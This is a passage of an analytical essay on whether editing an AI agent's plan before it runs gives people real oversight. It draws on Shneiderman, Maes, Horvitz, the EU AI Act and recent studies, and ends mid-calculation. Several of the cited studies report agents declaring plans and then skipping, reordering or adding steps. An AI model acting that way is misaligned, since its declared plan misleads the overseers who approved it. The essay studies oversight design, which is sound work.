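# Editing an AI agent's plan before it runs: Horvitz's mixed-initiative principles and the limits of human review

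## Plans, widgets and what counts as a check

Plan review lets a person supervise an AI agent by inspecting and, if they wish, editing its planned steps before it carries out any of them. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by operating other software, such as email, a web browser or a command line. Some agents present their plan as a structured document with fields to fill in, sliders to move and steps to drag or delete.

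Editable plans draw on two older lines of work on how people and computers share a task. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman championed direct manipulation, a style of interface in which users act on visible objects and can quickly make and reverse changes. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the system may take the next step. Both suggest that letting people edit a plan is a good idea. The question is whether editing an agent's plan before it runs gives a person real oversight of the agent, or whether people can adjust a plan to their liking and still miss what is wrong with it.

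### Agents, tool calls and plans

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model; the harness (the surrounding software that holds instructions, memory, permissions and approval screens); the environment in which actions take effect; and the person or institution that delegates the task. The plan screen is part of the harness, so two products built on the same model can differ a good deal in what they let a user see and change.

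The model acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name an operation and supply its arguments. A call to send an email, for example, includes an address, a subject and a body. The service that receives the call can verify the caller, reject a malformed request and keep a record. These checks deal with form, and Zhu and Cai point out that a well-formed call can still contain the wrong argument or violate a preference the user never stated. A series of individually permitted calls can also produce an outcome that the rules forbid, as they note.

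A plan can be written as a script or as a declarative plan. A script lists commands, such as "open the ledger, sort by due date, copy the first address." A declarative plan states the end result, such as "every customer with a long-overdue invoice has received one reminder." *From Imperative to Declarative* (2025), which concerns agents that operate desktop software, uses the example of a scrollbar. The model specifies that the bar should be at 50%, and the interface works out the movements. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) applies the same separation to whole business processes, so that one definition can run on several technical systems. Reviewers can compare an end state with what they want more easily than they can trace forty commands in their heads, but a declarative plan doesn't show them how the software will reach that state.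 In practice the two styles mix, and even the workflow language combines fixed sequences with points where the model picks the tool.

Suppose that on 2 December an office manager at a small firm asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent replies with a four-part plan. Each part has a widget, an on-screen control that changes only that part.

| Part of the plan | What the agent proposes | Widget |
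|---|---|---|
| Recipient filter | Customers with an invoice marked "unpaid" | Menu of invoice statuses |
| Cut-off date | Invoices due before 1 December | Date picker |
| Message template | A polite reminder with slots for name, amount and invoice number | Text box |
| Send step | One email per customer, immediately | A step the manager can drag, delete or switch to "save as drafts" |

Suppose that these settings select forty customers. Below the plan is a button marked Run.

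### Four moments of review

The manager can review the plan before the agent runs it. She can allow or refuse each email, if the agent waits for her decision. She can also watch the run and interrupt it, or read the sent folder afterwards.

If she reviews the plan before it runs, she can correct any mistake before it affects a customer, but she sees only a filter, not the forty customers it will select. If she approves each action, she sees the real names and amounts, but she has to do it forty times. Watching the run helps with surprises if she is looking at the right moment, but forty emails can go out in seconds. The sent folder gives her the best evidence, but by then she can only apologise and fix next month's plan.

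Zhu and Cai find joint planning, action approval, intervention and final verification in existing interfaces, but they caution that the presence of these features doesn't prove that people notice every hazard or understand what they approve. Approval prompts may come too often, be too technical to follow, or arrive after the decision that mattered. Once the manager has accepted a bad filter, for example, the invoice agent's forty prompts come too late, because each one concerns an email that looks reasonable.

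Developers have been moving away from simple approve-or-reject gates, partly because people who face a stream of prompts start to approve them without reading them. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that a person can change the parameters of a proposed action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Singapore's government guidance reserves human approval for defined checkpoints, including irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Letting reviewers edit is better than offering only yes or no because they can repair a proposal that is nearly right, but it doesn't ensure that they read the proposal.

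### Four kinds of error

Suppose the firm gives its customers a month's grace, so the right cut-off is 1 November, but the agent has proposed 1 December. The wrong date is visible in a widget made for changing it, so the manager only has to look at the date and remember the rule to catch the mistake.

The manager can't find a missing step just by checking the steps listed in the plan. The bookkeeper enters bank payments only on Fridays, so a careful person would check the bank account before writing to anybody, but the plan doesn't include this. To notice that, the manager has to think through how she would do the job herself.

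A value can look right but rest on an unstated assumption. The ledger marks an invoice "unpaid" whether the customer has forgotten it or is disputing it. The manager wants the unpaid invoices and the menu is set to "unpaid", but the agent is about to send a friendly reminder to a customer who is disputing the bill. The manager can't tell this from the menu, because the relevant fact is in the ledger.

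Finally, the agent may execute a plan wrongly even when every field is correct, for example by skipping the cut-off or writing to some customers twice. Plan review cannot catch these errors because they happen after the review.

That last risk is easy to underestimate when a plan looks tidy. Many harnesses give the model its plan as text and then let it choose one action at a time. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan advisory. They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight planning conditions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left steps out or took them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced the deviations.

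Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of planned steps the agent performs, the share it performs in the planned order, and a fraction that drops below one when it adds kinds of step that aren't in the plan. In the invoice plan, an agent that ignored the cut-off date but did the other three steps in order would score (3/4 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.83 out of 1, even though it would send reminders to customers still within their month's grace.

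Liu and colleagues also found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and that adding a sensible extra step early on could make results worse when the step did not fit the way the model had learned to work. These findings come from coding and may not carry over to invoicing, but a manager who adds the missing bank check can't assume that the agent will now do the whole job better.

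In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. In simulated household tasks, software repair and one set of web-browsing tasks, the models carried out every planned step in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On a second set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less reliably. On the first set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 fully carried out 73% of its shortest plans but 6% of those with more than ten steps. These figures are rough, because on a sample of 100 runs the automatic verifier agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed only modestly with each other. The models are also smaller than those in the leading commercial products, and the larger models may keep to their plans better.

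Oota and colleagues tested a remedy in which a program reads the plan and dispatches its steps, so that their order no longer depends on the model. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it was only shown the plan. A program that followed a fixed plan exactly raised this to only 56%. That setup is the closest match to running a plan the user has approved. A program that revised the remaining steps after each result reached 63%, and one that broke the task into subgoals and delegated them reached 84%. The best figure, 92%, came from trying several plans and keeping the best outcome, which someone sending real emails can't do. Plan review therefore involves a trade-off, because an agent that revises its plan as it works can recover from surprises but no longer runs the plan the manager approved.

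Plans that looked good also did not reliably lead to good results. A language model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's grade and the run's success was never above 0.18. Most of the average grades were near the top of the scale, which limits what a correlation can show, and a person who knows the subject may judge plans better than a model does. Still, the result is a reason not to approve a plan just because it reads well.

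For the invoice agent, this depends on where the date picker's value goes. Changing the date changes who receives an email if the value goes straight into the query that selects customers, but if the value is added to the model's instructions as text, the user is only asking the model to use the new date.

### Steering and checking

People steer an editable plan when they change it to suit what they want, as when the manager softens the template or moves the send step to Monday morning. They check it when they look for errors, including errors in the parts they don't want to change. The two activities look much the same to an observer.

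Steering and checking can happen separately. A manager who spends ten minutes on the wording but never looks at the date has steered the agent without checking its plan. A colleague who compares the filter with the ledger, looks up the grace period, finds no errors and presses Run has checked the plan thoroughly, but the software's log doesn't show it. Edit counts are therefore weak evidence of checking, although they are the easiest thing to record. A better test is to plant errors and measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops. Accepting a machine's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

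Widgets probably help with one of the two activities more than the other. Each widget lets the user adjust something already in the plan, so the bank check that the agent left out has no widget. I would expect widgets to help most when a visible field has a wrong value.

### What a review needs in order to count as oversight

One standard comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret that output correctly, to disregard, override or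 reverse it, and to stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). An agent that sends payment reminders would not ordinarily count as high-risk. Article 14 is still useful here because it describes what oversight involves, and a button marked Run provides very little of that.

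The clause on automation bias is the most relevant to the problem with plan review, but it only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning above the invoice plan might satisfy a duty to raise awareness, but the manager would still be reviewing a finished plan on a busy afternoon, with a large button to approve it.

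Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take a more general approach in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The authors exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A date picker whose value the agent can ignore is close to a pseudo-option.

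Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. This knowledge need not be perfect, but the manager cannot get enough of it from the four fields, because they don't show that "unpaid" has two meanings in the ledger. A preview of the forty names and the state of each account would help her more here than another slider.

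Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive to the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing an invoice plan that has been right for eleven months presents a milder form of the same problem.

Fitting intentions means the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone whose job is to bring in cash by the end of the month has a reason to let doubtful reminders go out. The paper describes a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to guard against unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates.

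Effectiveness on this account is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. The account also holds that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the manager had no way of learning that some of the invoices were in dispute, clicking Run does not make her responsible for that mistake.

Article 14's list covers knowledge and the power to intervene fairly well, but it includes nothing equivalent to fitting intentions, which interface design can influence only to a limited extent. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) concede in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though they suggest that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

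One obstacle that Sterz and colleagues discuss applies especially to plan review. People who see a system's output first become selectively aware of whatever agrees with it, and a plan that arrives with every field filled in is that kind of output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves beforehand seems to partly counter the effect, but also makes users like the system less.

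### Supervision by specification

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a philosophical case for doing much of the supervision before an agent acts. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but if she reviewed only the overall pattern, she would learn of some harms too late. The agent has a decent reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision, an outcome she would never have accepted.

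Under the proposal, she sets out a "normative agenda" in advance, covering the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. After the agent runs, she compares the results with the agenda and revises the agenda. The hand-back conditions matter because the proposal is meant to complement intervention during the run, not replace it.

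This is the best theoretical support for editing before execution, but it supports something richer than four fields and a button. An agenda for the invoice agent would apply from month to month and tell it to recover the money without souring relations with regular customers, leave disputed invoices alone, and ask before chasing any sum above 5,000 euros. The plan on the manager's screen covers a single run and records settings without the reasons for them. Baum and colleagues insist that an agenda must preserve reasons and their exceptions, and that a closed list of rules fails this test even when it gives the right answer in each case.

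 In their account the person writes the agenda. In plan review the agent writes the plan, and the person corrects it.

Baum and colleagues also classify the ways such supervision fails. In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or wrong for the job, as with the bad date and the missing bank check. In a translation failure, the software does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use. The case of the manager who means "forgotten" when the ledger has only "unpaid" could be described this way. In a compliance failure, the agent departs from the agenda as it runs. In an inspection failure, nobody compares the results with the agenda, or the records do not allow it. They hold the provider responsible for translation and compliance, and the person in charge responsible for careless specification or inspection.

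They take seriously the objection that all this produces an illusion of control. Documented agendas and revision records look like supervision even when nobody is supervising, and a firm can turn them into what they call "oversight theatre". They reply that their requirements make the illusion easier to identify but do not prevent it. They would postpone deploying any high-risk system that cannot meet those requirements. They offer no experiments of their own. One question they leave to empirical research is which interfaces let people express their reasons and which reduce those reasons to lists of rules.

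## Shneiderman's direct manipulation, applied to a plan that has not yet run

The date picker, the menu and the draggable step in the invoice plan all come from direct manipulation. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman tried to explain why people delighted in a few programs but merely put up with most. He identified three properties that full-page text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc, video games and design software had in common. The object the user cares about stays on the screen. The user moves things or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect appears at once. He added a fourth property, that beginners can start with a few operations and learn the rest later.

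His favourite example was driving. To go left, a driver turns the wheel, watches the view change and adjusts. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then a second command to find out where the car was. He argued that programs with these properties rarely need error messages, because the result of a mistake and its remedy are both obvious. For example, a player who has moved a spaceship too far left moves it back to the right. Much of his evidence was users' enthusiasm, though he also cited a dissertation in which work took half as long with full-page editors as with editors that showed one line at a time.

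### Why errors show

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, doubted that a checklist of features could explain the appeal of direct manipulation, and looked for the cause in the mental effort an interface requires. They described a gulf of execution, between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether the goal has been met. In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally, which is unnecessary if the gauge shows the rate itself.

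Direct manipulation makes errors visible by narrowing the gulf of evaluation. The display uses the same terms as the user's goal and changes after every small action, so the user can compare each result with what they intended while only one recent action could have caused a mismatch.

A widget can make a plan very easy to change without making it any easier to judge. In the invoice plan, the gulf of execution is tiny, since the manager can change the cut-off to 1 November with two clicks. But the gulf of evaluation is wide, because her goal concerns particular customers and the screen shows her a date and the word "unpaid". She has to work out which customers those settings select.

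### The 1997 debate

By the 1990s some researchers thought direct manipulation was reaching its limits. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab was building software agents, programs that learned a user's interests and acted for the user in the background. She and Shneiderman debated the two approaches at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) includes excerpts from those debates.

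Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display and predict what the system would do, so that they would take responsibility for the outcome. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases, plotted by how long each had waited for a decision on treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited far longer. Some odd lines looked like a bug until his team clicked on them and found a group of young people brought in on drug charges in one county on one day. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything that people notice in such a display.

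Maes replied that the web was too large, disorderly and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. In Kasbah, her group's system for selling second-hand goods, a seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and keep its price high until near the end. The agent would then negotiate alone. Like the invoice plan, these instructions fix a few settings before the agent starts work, but Kasbah's sellers chose the settings themselves, while the office manager receives hers already filled in.

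Maes was willing to give up control over the details as long as the job came out more or less right and saved her time. She insisted that users must never feel out of control and must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman also spoke of giving users the feeling of being in control. That feeling is too weak a standard for oversight, because a stop button that does nothing can provide it.

Shneiderman and Maes differed less over responsibility than the format suggested. Shneiderman objected that talk of autonomous agents hides the people who cause computer failures, whether programmers or operators. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, and didn't see why the problem was special to agents. A difference that matters more for the invoice case came out when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she had concentrated on uses where a mistake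 does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off. A wrong reminder to a good customer does more harm than a dull web page, so Maes's defence of delegation only partly covers the invoice case.

Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt below the surface, as a car engine does, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that the most successful ones so far were almost invisible. Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed coupling the two approaches.

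Shneiderman also repeated a remark from a leading AI researcher, who thought most of thirty years of work on automatic planning had been wasted because the interface got too little attention. When users received a finished system, they would say that they really wanted to "change these parameters", but the designers had given them no way to do it. This second-hand story is the closest the debate comes to editable plans. It shows that users wanted to steer the system, but not whether they would have spotted a bad plan.

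The argument is still open. *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), from the computer interface conference UIST, says neither side won the original debate and announces a return debate between the two for 4 November 2026.

### High automation with high control

Much of the 1997 argument rested on the assumption that a user who gains automation loses control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) traced that assumption to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. The invoice agent is at level 5 whether the manager sees four fields or a full list of customers, so the scale doesn't measure the difference that matters most to her.

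Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes instead of at opposite ends of one line, and argued that designers should often aim for high levels of both. An airbag has high automation and low human control because there is no time for anyone to intervene. A phone camera has high levels of both. It sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows a preview of the picture, so a user who sees it focusing on a bush can tap the person behind it to refocus.

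A mishap at one of the 1997 debates shows what that preview adds. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, not knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost every picture had a sharp backdrop and blurred speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for giving no instructions, the photographer, and the camera's design, which gave no proper feedback.

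The two-axis chart is useful because it allows for an agent that does most of the work under close human direction, but it doesn't show that any particular plan screen achieves this. Shneiderman's positive examples include thermostats, lifts and dishwashers, which have few settings and produce familiar results. He acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control, and his list of unsolved problems included the difficulty of staying vigilant when people seldom have to act.

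Shneiderman's recent proposal looks much like an editable plan. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he suggests that people begin with a request in ordinary language and refine it with sliders, check boxes and form fields, for which AI can set the defaults. His examples are online shopping and sites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels. On a booking site, a person can try many settings before committing, and each change brings up real tables, flights or rooms. The invoice plan has the same controls, but changing them doesn't bring up real results because the plan has not yet run.

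### The invoice plan, property by property

The plan meets Shneiderman's requirement for physical actions in place of command syntax, since the manager can move a date or drag a step directly. Her edits are also quick, small and reversible. Before the plan runs, she can switch the cut-off between 1 December and 1 November as often as she likes without doing any harm.

Those qualities disappear once she presses Run. The effect on customers comes later than the edit that caused it, is repeated forty times, and can't be undone from the screen. Unlike a driver, she can't learn from the consequence of one edit before making the next, because the consequence comes too late.

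The plan also fails on the first property, because the object of interest isn't on the screen. She cares about the customers and the emails they will receive, but the plan only describes them. Hutchins and colleagues drew this distinction with a listing of computer files. If the listing shows only names, operating on a name does nothing to the file, so the user is working with a description of the files. They also observed that direct manipulation has trouble with variables and with telling a single item from a whole class, and the plan refers to a class, "customers with an unpaid invoice." They recommended a script for repetitive work, which would include sending these forty near-identical reminders.

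One of Shneiderman's 1983 examples did involve delayed execution. A worker guides an industrial robot's hand through a spray-painting job while a computer records the movements, and the robot later repeats them by itself. A person has therefore done the whole job once before the robot does it alone, whereas nobody has tried out the invoice plan before the manager sees it.

The 1983 properties of direct manipulation also support steering a plan much better than checking it, because they show people the consequences of what they have just done. In Shneiderman's examples the user starts each action, so the mistakes that show up are mostly the user's own. The wrong cut-off date was in the invoice plan before the manager opened it. Nothing on the screen draws her attention to it, while every change she makes to the template or the sending time gets an immediate response. A responsive screen could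 therefore leave her more confident about fields she never examined.

### Previews, dry runs and undo

Designers can restore some of the missing feedback with a preview that applies the filter to the real ledger and lists the forty customers, with the due date, the amount and any note of a dispute. The manager would see the disputed bills without touching any control. If the list also updated as she changed the cut-off date, she would see names drop out as she moved it back to 1 November. The plan would then begin to behave like VisiCalc, where changing one cell immediately updated every cell that depended on it. A chart of the invoices by days overdue, with a line marking the end of the month's grace, would show the agent's mistake much as the chart of young offenders showed the late decisions.

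Shneiderman's early experiments give a reason to use the screen space for customers instead of a more polished diagram of steps. People with a detailed flowchart understood, debugged and modified programs no better than people with only the code. In another experiment, people given documentation of a program's data consistently did better than those given documentation of its flow of control. These were programming tasks from decades ago, but a plan made of steps also describes flow of control.

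In a dry run, the agent does the whole job except for sending. The user can then check the forty finished emails for a wrong amount, a duplicate or a skipped cut-off, which no preview of the filter could catch. But a language model may act differently the next time, and Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their own plans. A clean dry run is therefore good evidence about the real run only if the software sends those same emails, without asking the agent to write them again.

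The "save as drafts" setting on the send step allows direct manipulation with ordinary mail software. A draft is the message that will go out, so the manager is now working on the object itself. She can change or delete it and see the result immediately, but she has forty messages to read.

Undo is the hardest property to recover. A ten-minute delay before sending would let her cancel the batch, but she cannot undo a reminder that a customer has already read.

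Other gaps remain however the screen is designed. Until the bookkeeper's Friday update, a customer who paid on Monday appears as unpaid in the plan, the preview and the drafts, because all three rely on the same ledger. Hutchins and colleagues warned that direct manipulation does not help someone who understands the task poorly, and a manager who doesn't know about the Friday update is in that position. The manager also has to read the preview, which is manageable on a quiet day with forty rows but not with four thousand.

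Shneiderman recommended interlocks for hazards that people can foresee. An interlock blocks a dangerous action whether or not anyone notices it. For example, hospital patients can give themselves pain relief by squeezing the trigger on a pump, and a lockout of six to ten minutes prevents an overdose. The firm's mail system could likewise block reminders on disputed accounts. That would protect the customer even if the manager approved the plan without reading it, but someone has to think of the rule first.

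Better models would prevent some of these errors, but Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue in *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, a workshop proposal, that the hallucinations, unpredictability, opacity and poor customisability of language models call for mixed-initiative interface design as well as better algorithms. The proposal reports no experiment, and models have improved a great deal since. Its argument is most convincing when the agent needs a fact that only a person knows. If the firm has never written down its month of grace, even an excellent model can't look it up. The agent has to get it from the manager, either by asking her or by showing her a date that she recognises as wrong.

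## Horvitz's principles and the value of asking before acting

Asking the manager a question takes her time, but an agent that doesn't ask has to guess what she wants. Horvitz treated the choice between asking and acting as a calculation that software could do. He developed his principles on LookOut, a prototype that added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

### LookOut's appointment form

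When the user opened an email, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or acted without asking.

When LookOut went ahead, it searched the email for a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in an email from yesterday meant today. Then it opened the calendar and filled in as much of an appointment form as it could. The user could edit the entries before saving them. LookOut was therefore producing structured, editable proposals in 1999, as the invoice agent does now.

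In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud and listened for answers such as "yeah" or "go away". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when people are too busy to reply. He demonstrated the system in a 1998 television commercial.

LookOut's mistakes were easy to spot and correct. The form appeared just after the user had read the email it was based on, so they could see if the date was wrong. They could then change a field or close the window, and even a bad guess left them near the right page of the calendar. The user also knew enough to judge the proposal, since it concerned their own plans for Thursday lunch.

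Of the errors in the invoice plan, only the wrong cut-off date is as easy to catch and correct as a wrong appointment in LookOut. Horvitz's paper includes data on timing but doesn't report how often users saved a wrong appointment, so the catch rate is unknown even for LookOut.

### What the twelve principles ask of a reviewer

Five of Horvitz's twelve principles describe a good assistant in general. It should offer real value over doing the job by hand, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user. The other seven are more relevant to whether a person should review a plan, and how.

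Horvitz held that designers should expect people to refine or complete an agent's work, and should make that efficient. Of his principles, this one most clearly supports editable plans. He also wanted users to be able to start and stop a service directly, and he wanted bad guesses to do little harm. A wrong field in a plan does little harm before the plan runs.

Under another principle, an agent should match the precision of its service to its uncertainty. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred software that did less but did it correctly. An invoice agent following this principle would leave the cut-off date blank if it found no record of a grace period. The manager might overlook a date that was already filled in, but she would have to supply a missing one before running the plan. This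 principle probably helps people check plans more than any of the others. But it works only if the agent recognizes when it should be uncertain. An agent that is certain about the meaning of "unpaid" will fill in that menu without indicating a problem.

Three principles discourage asking often. Horvitz wanted agents to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, to ask only about key uncertainties while allowing for the burden of bothering someone needlessly, and to take account of the user's attention. His team timed how long people spent on an email before they turned to scheduling. People spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. An invoice agent built this way might ask about the grace period once and then leave the manager alone. It would also avoid presenting its plan during a busy afternoon. But the timing study measured when people were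 ready to accept help, and they may need longer to check what the agent offers.

None of the twelve principles requires the user to verify anything. Users steer by refining a result when they already want something different, and they stop a service when they have already noticed a problem.

The principle of continued learning could make matters worse. LookOut stored a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, which was reasonable evidence of what the user wanted. An invoice agent that learned from approvals in the same way would count a plan the manager approved without reading as a good one, and propose 1 December again next month.

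### When to act, when to ask

Horvitz's decision rule begins with the probability p that the user has a certain goal G, given the evidence so far. In LookOut, the goal was to schedule something and the evidence was the text of the email. The system could act (A) or not act (¬A). Each combination of action and goal has a utility u between zero and one, which measures how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are:

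eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Asking the user, which Horvitz called dialog (D), has an equation of the same form, with the utilities u(D,G) and u(D,¬G). Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the service, but much better if the user doesn't. This gives two thresholds: the system should do nothing below p*¬A,D, ask between p*¬A,D and p*D,A, and act above p*D,A.

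The following utilities are an illustration and don't come from Horvitz.

| | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Acting is therefore worth p, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p, and asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p. Asking and doing nothing are worth the same when 0.8 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. Asking and acting are worth the same when p = 0.8 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. With these numbers, the system should ask when p is between those two values, which is most of the range.

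The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the system should require stronger evidence before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system should act on weaker evidence. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

### The same rule in language-model agents

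*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models. A model listed what the user might want, assigned a probability to each possibility, and estimated how much each possible answer to a question would improve its final choice. It asked the question with the largest expected improvement, but only if that improvement exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, across tasks that included guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping.

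The rule worked less well when the penalty for asking was high. In a set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0, because it still asked questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty.

An agent may not need to ask first if the user can easily correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) included the possibility of later correction in the value of acting. On simulated household tasks, the paper's agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, with about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer,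 the agent often calculated that asking first would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging whether to ask, and they asked for fewer clarifications the more reasoning effort they used.

Those findings support Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from bad guesses. They also suggest that plan review might be worth the effort before actions such as emailing a customer a reminder, which can't be corrected as easily as a wrong answer on a screen.

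Horvitz's equations cover one decision at a time, while an agent may take dozens of steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole tasks. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. Their program places checkpoints to minimise the expected time people spend confirming results, finding the faulty step and waiting while the agent redoes the work.

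Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but slightly lengthened the task when it went wrong late. Plan review is the earliest possible checkpoint, so it should save the most rework when the mistake is already in the plan. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using the estimated reliability of each step to decide which parts of a plan a person must review.

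All three projects assume that the person's answer is sound. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to simulate the users, and the simulated users in the second project received their intentions in advance. Zhou and colleagues treat every step up to a confirmed checkpoint as correct. Yet in their own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in five of forty trials. Two of those trials were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had gone wrong. In the other three, the agent was playing a cooking game, and participants noticed an unexpected result but didn't find the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later.

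*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to a user's preferences, gives a rule for when to ask a user whose answers may be wrong. Asking is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of error is greater than the answer's error rate plus a penalty for asking. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time gains nothing by consulting a person who is wrong 10% of the time. The rule holds only if errors are equally likely in both directions. People reviewing plans may approve bad ones far more often than they reject good ones, so the two kinds of mistake need to be treated separately.

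### If the reviewer misses bad plans

We can apply the illustration above to this case by redefining G to mean that the user would want the plan run if they understood what it would do. Acting then means running the plan without review, doing nothing means dropping it, and asking means having the user review it.

LookOut's users could hardly be wrong about whether they wanted an appointment, but the manager can easily misjudge whether she wants this plan because she doesn't know what it will do to the customers with disputed bills. Suppose reviewers catch a share d of unwanted plans. Catching one is still worth 0.8, and missing one is worth 0 because the plan runs, so the utility of asking when the plan is unwanted falls from 0.8 to 0.8d.

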